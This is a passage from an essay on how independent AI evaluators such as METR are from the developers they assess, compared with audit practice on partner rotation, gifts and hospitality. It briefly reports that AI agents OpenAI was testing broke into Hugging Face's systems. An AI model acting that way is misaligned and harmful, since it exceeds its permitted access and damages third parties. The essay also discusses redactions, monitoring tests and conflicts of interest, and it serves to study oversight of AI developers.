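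Rotation also takes extra work. Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours rose after a change of partner while fees fell. Firms prepared by having the next partner shadow the current one. AI evaluators could do this too, although the successor would then get to know the developer's staff before taking over.

A company may also be able to get its old partner back. In China, partners can return after two years away, and *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* finds that they were more likely to return to clients that had just faced larger adjustments. These companies may have been escaping a strict replacement, but the study also links returns to practical matters such as the cost of switching and how busy the partner was.

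### Gifts to auditors

Most research on gifts to auditors has relied on people's opinions. Pany and Reckers (1980) found that gifts and discounts of even minimal value significantly affected shareholders' perceptions of an auditor's independence, whereas the client's relative size did not. *The influence of the types of NAS provisions and gifts hospitality on auditor independence* (Law, 2010) found no such effect of gifts or hospitality on perceived independence in Hong Kong ("NAS" means services other than auditing). *Threats to Auditor Independence*, a questionnaire study in Iran by Mirzay Fashami, Boolaky and Omoteso, concluded that bribery threatened independence but that gifts, given Iranian culture, did not.

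These answers are relevant to independence in appearance, and they suggest that views of an ordinary gift vary between countries and perhaps over time. An AI evaluator whose reports are read around the world would do best to follow the strictest of those views. But the answers cannot show whether a gift changes what an auditor writes. Alwadani and Aljaaidi (2024) studied the acceptance of gifts and discounts at 62 Saudi audit firms, but they measured only a correlation, so gifts might weaken an auditor's independence, or auditors who were already less independent might accept more gifts.

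No known study isolates the effect of gifts or hospitality on the findings of working auditors or inspectors. The best evidence on auditors concerns who pays for the audit and who knows whom. The evidence on gifts comes from studies of students and doctors.

### An experiment on free lunches

A company that audits factories could run the missing test by deciding at random, before each visit, whether it or the factory paid for the auditors' lunch. The auditors would eat the same food with the same managers either way, so only the gift would differ. To measure the effect of familiarity, the company could also randomize whether the auditors ate with the managers or separately. Inspectors who didn't know about the lunches would then revisit some of the factories, as the colleges did in Gujarat, to find violations the auditors had missed.

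The test would have to be large because the number of violations varies a great deal between audits. Having the factory pay for the whole audit reduced the count by 0.6 violations. If a free lunch had as much effect, about 2,700 audits would give an 80% chance of detecting it, according to a standard calculation from the spread in Short and colleagues' data. That is roughly a year's work for the company they studied. An effect half as large, which seems more plausible for a free lunch, would require four times as many audits.

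AI evaluators carry out far too few audits for that, but each audit could provide more information. Someone independent of the developer could plant ten known flaws in a test copy of a monitoring system and count how many the evaluators reported. If hospitality reduced the share reported from 70% to 60%, about 70 visits, half with hospitality and half without, would be enough to detect the change. More visits would be needed if evaluators who missed one flaw tended to miss others.

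The evaluators would have to consent to an experiment without knowing exactly what it tested. If they knew it was about the lunches, they would probably judge the developer more carefully after every free meal.

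## What AI evaluators have disclosed about working inside developers

Nobody has run the lunch experiment on AI evaluators, so the closest evidence is what they publish about their own work. METR has published detailed accounts of what developers gave it and what they removed from its reports. It has also admitted that wanting to stay on good terms with the companies affected some of its decisions.

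### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra worked for METR, while Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research on a contract with METR. They expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice.

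METR took no payment, in line with its standard policy, but it accepted free API credits and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the six days. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a whole basic audit might cost that much. But the investigators used the credits to analyse OpenAI's records, so they were a working tool rather than a donation. METR could also have afforded to buy the credits, which were worth about 0.6% of what it had raised over the previous six months.

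Along with the credits, OpenAI granted the investigators two requests that it could have refused even if they had paid for the credits. It raised the limit on how fast they could run its model from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. It also switched off filters that had been blocking their work because it involved cybersecurity, a step Wijk and colleagues call crucial.

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed in an article the day before, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. OpenAI also defined the period under investigation, June 26 to July 13. The agreement excluded the three things a business customer of OpenAI would probably most want to know: how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach spread, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were any good.

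OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the report. For example, the investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. According to a statement at the top of the public report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes a removal.

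The investigators sent OpenAI six drafts between August 1 and August 21, and the company responded four times. Some of its comments were unrelated to confidentiality, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Many of these changes may have been improvements, but an evaluator who likes or needs the developer is also most likely to give way on emphasis and tone.

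The investigators had written part of their first draft at OpenAI. The morning after they left, the company sent it to their outside accounts so that they could continue. OpenAI controlled the handover of a draft about itself, which raises the same threat as the company laptop in the invented visit. Nothing suggests that OpenAI misused this position.

Wijk and colleagues describe the terms, set-up and timeline, and explain the fee and the credits, but do not say who paid for meals, travel or lodging. This omission is not evidence that OpenAI paid. METR is based in Berkeley and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so the investigators may not have needed a hotel. They worked until 10 p.m. on the last day of the first visit, so there was presumably at least one dinner to pay for.

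### Working relationships and judgement calls

In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents in future. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

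The first consideration is close to a self-interest threat, because METR needs access to do its work. The second is more public-spirited, since everyone benefits if developers let investigators in. But either could lead an evaluator to soften its description of a problem, and a good motive for doing so doesn't help a reader who wants to know how serious the problem was. Wijk and colleagues do not list the affected judgements in the footnote. If an accounting firm put such a footnote in its opinion on a listed company, the SEC would probably want to know which judgements it meant.

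METR had made a similar admission in May. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company approved what non-public information could appear in the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, and METR calls this an improvement on earlier arrangements. They received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

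However, a company could leave without a public announcement at any time before it approved the release of its information. If a fifth developer had joined, disliked its private report and left, readers would not know. METR says its need for good relationships influenced the design of the process, including this silent exit, and smaller decisions such as how hard to resist redactions.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful editor would cut such claims, but readers can't tell whether METR cut equally weak flattering claims as readily. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This was a bigger loss for readers, because a business choosing between two developers needs those comparisons.

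### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had more access in its next big assessment, but more was removed from the public version. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

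Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that METR had "complete independence to form their own conclusions", and accepted that the redactions made its work harder to check. He said the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious safety argument, but readers can't tell which reason applied to which redaction, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

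Despite the redactions, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic. It reported in November that the company was speeding up, although Anthropic's chief executive had called in September for the industry to slow down. Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

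| | OpenAI investigation | Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of work (2026) | Six days between July 29 and August 16 | February 16 to March 16 | August 12 to October 29 |
| What the developer could remove | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | Any non-public information about itself | Any non-public information |
| What METR reports about removals | Nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted | Nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted | Most of the evidence it found most useful |

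METR has also been willing to criticise Anthropic's reasoning publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought that Anthropic's staff survey had too small a sample and provided little evidence about the overall risk.

Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that the public could not see. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark where this evidence informed its own conclusions, but it did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

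### Whether this counts as independent

Critics of the OpenAI investigation argue that nobody in another industry would call it independent. OpenAI set the dates, helped to choose the questions and could redact the report. It could also withdraw the credits, slow the investigators down or decline to invite them again. OpenAI could still take public credit for allowing an independent investigation.

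One reader commented below METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". METR has been open about that dependence for some time. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to give METR access as one factor in how much auditing it would do.

Some critics want governments to require access after serious incidents, as they do in aviation. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates airliner crashes whether or not the airline agrees, and the airline can't veto its questions.

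The main reply is that nobody had such powers over OpenAI, so the realistic alternative to a restricted investigation was OpenAI's own account. The investigators received more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. During the second visit, they worked out that their transcripts covered only a minority of the relevant activity and pushed for more. OpenAI repeated the analysis, put the share at roughly 30%, and supplied a larger set that covered a bit over 90%. The investigation continued after the first two days, which suggests it was not purely for show.

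METR has not obviously lost access by publishing frank reports either. One of its employees worked inside Anthropic for three weeks before METR criticised the company's risk report in May. Anthropic still opened its records to METR for an assessment in August, although the two had begun planning it earlier in the year. In October, METR published the results of another three-week visit, during which one of its employees and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. But continued access could mean either that a developer tolerates criticism or that the criticism has been mild.

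The work was valuable, as its defenders say, but it did not meet Adan and colleagues' definition of independence. The OpenAI investigators chose most of their methods and drew their own conclusions, but they could not publish freely and did not fully control the scope. "Outside investigation" would be a fairer description, and it would still give OpenAI credit for letting them in.

### What evaluators can't report about themselves

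Even if an evaluator discloses that it accepted $400,000 of credits, it can't tell readers what it would have written if the developer had no power over it. METR knows that relationships affected some of its decisions, but the people who made those decisions are also assessing whether they mattered. METR's staff may see their own bias as clearly as the Munich students did, or they may underestimate it, as the agents in the company-sale experiment did.

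Published disclosures also leave out work that never led to a publication. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), when METR handles information about an unreleased model, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they use a codename. This is sensible security, but if developers can also withdraw from an assessment without public notice, outsiders cannot find out how many have done so, or why. If developers tend to withdraw when the findings are bad, the published reports will be too favourable as a group, even if each is accurate.

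Evaluators help readers more by listing what they removed than by saying that none of it mattered. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of this had affected the conclusions. Readers had to take his word for that, but they could see that the removed material was the kind of thing a company might reasonably want to keep private.

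Judging evaluators by what they disclose also risks punishing honesty. METR looks compromised partly because it has disclosed its compromises, while critics have nothing to quote from an evaluator that publishes nothing about its relationships. A business customer comparing two evaluators can't infer that the one that discloses less is more independent.

Evaluators could let an outsider whom both sides trust check part of this without publishing any secrets. The outsider would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the six drafts that went to OpenAI, and sort the changes into corrections, necessary redactions and softer wording. This would miss anything the evaluators softened before writing the first draft.

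### The FrontierMath dispute

Disclosure can also come too late for the people who needed it. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose this until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Earlier models had solved less than 2%.

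In January 2025 an Epoch contractor wrote online that many mathematicians who contributed problems had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen.

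Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that agreement. The released version of o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but OpenAI had used a different version of the model, possibly with more computing power and a different selection of problems. An earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians decide whether they wanted to help OpenAI, though it would not have changed either score. It would also have let readers of the December announcement know that the company had paid for the test and seen most of the answers.

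The failure came from the contract, because once Epoch had accepted the confidentiality clause, its staff could not tell the mathematicians who was paying without breaking it. METR avoided this problem in 2026 by getting OpenAI to agree in advance that METR could describe the terms. An evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy should therefore forbid it to sign any contract that hides who is paying. Otherwise, a later contract could override the evaluator's promise to disclose.

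### Staff who change sides

Evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group of people. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, came from OpenAI.

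People also move from evaluators to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, a few months after the institute had tested one of the company's models. Federal law bars government employees from taking part in matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job, and nothing suggests that Kelly broke this rule. The private evaluators described earlier have published no equivalent rule.

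A rule against joining a developer would not cover every move that could create a conflict of interest. In April 2025 Besiroglu and two colleagues left Epoch to found Mechanize, which builds environments for training AI agents. AI developers are the natural customers for these environments. An evaluator who hopes to sell to a developer has much the same reason to stay friendly with it as one who hopes to work there.

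These moves do not show that anyone's judgement suffered. Former employees know how a developer works and where its weaknesses are likely to be, and some leave because they dislike what they saw. But others still have friends there, or hold shares they can't easily sell. The Chinese studies that linked shared universities to lenient audits suggest that even weaker ties can affect an auditor's judgement.

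Outsiders would struggle to find such ties. METR's staff page lists names and job titles but not previous employers. It also lists Greenblatt, who was Redwood's chief scientist when Wijk and colleagues published their report. Having two organisations investigate OpenAI together was therefore a weaker cross-check than it might seem. Disclosing each person's former employers, and any shares they still hold in them, would let readers see the connections without excluding anyone from the work.

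### Whether dinners are too small to matter

A dinner seems trivial compared with access and jobs, and an evaluator who can resist those is unlikely to be corrupted by a meal. If OpenAI had paid for the three investigators' meals and hotel rooms for all six days, at $75 a day for food and $250 a night for a room per person, the total would have been $5,850, or about 1.5% of the value of the credits. Only OpenAI could have given them access to its internal records, and a job at a leading developer can pay several hundred thousand dollars a year, plus shares.

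A ban on accepting dinners could mislead readers if it made an evaluator seem more independent than it was. An organisation might announce that its staff pay for their own coffee without mentioning that one developer could end its research programme by closing an account.

This objection is right about priorities. If METR could change only one thing in its agreements, it should ask for guaranteed access after a critical report, or a ban on redactions that only spare the company embarrassment. Either would matter far more than who pays for meals. But METR doesn't have to choose, because no developer will give up its redaction rights in exchange for being allowed to pay for meals.

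Evaluators can also refuse dinner much more easily than access, because they need access to do the evaluation. Accountants make the same distinction between a client's fee and its dinners. The credits were used for the tests, whereas a dinner goes to the person who will write the findings.

Comparing the prices also assumes that a cheaper benefit has less influence. The Munich experiment and the studies of doctors' meals give reason to doubt that. A dinner's low price is therefore a poor reason to assume that it wouldn't sway an experienced evaluator, though this research doesn't show that it would.

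The strongest argument for the rule is that it protects the appearance of independence at little cost. Readers of METR's footnote already know that relationships affected some of its decisions at OpenAI. If they later learned that OpenAI had also taken the investigators out to dinner, they would trust the report less, even if the dinner had changed nothing. METR could prevent this for a few thousand dollars a visit, although it would still depend on OpenAI for access. Wijk and colleagues disclosed the fee and the credits in a few sentences, and could have added one saying who paid for the meals.
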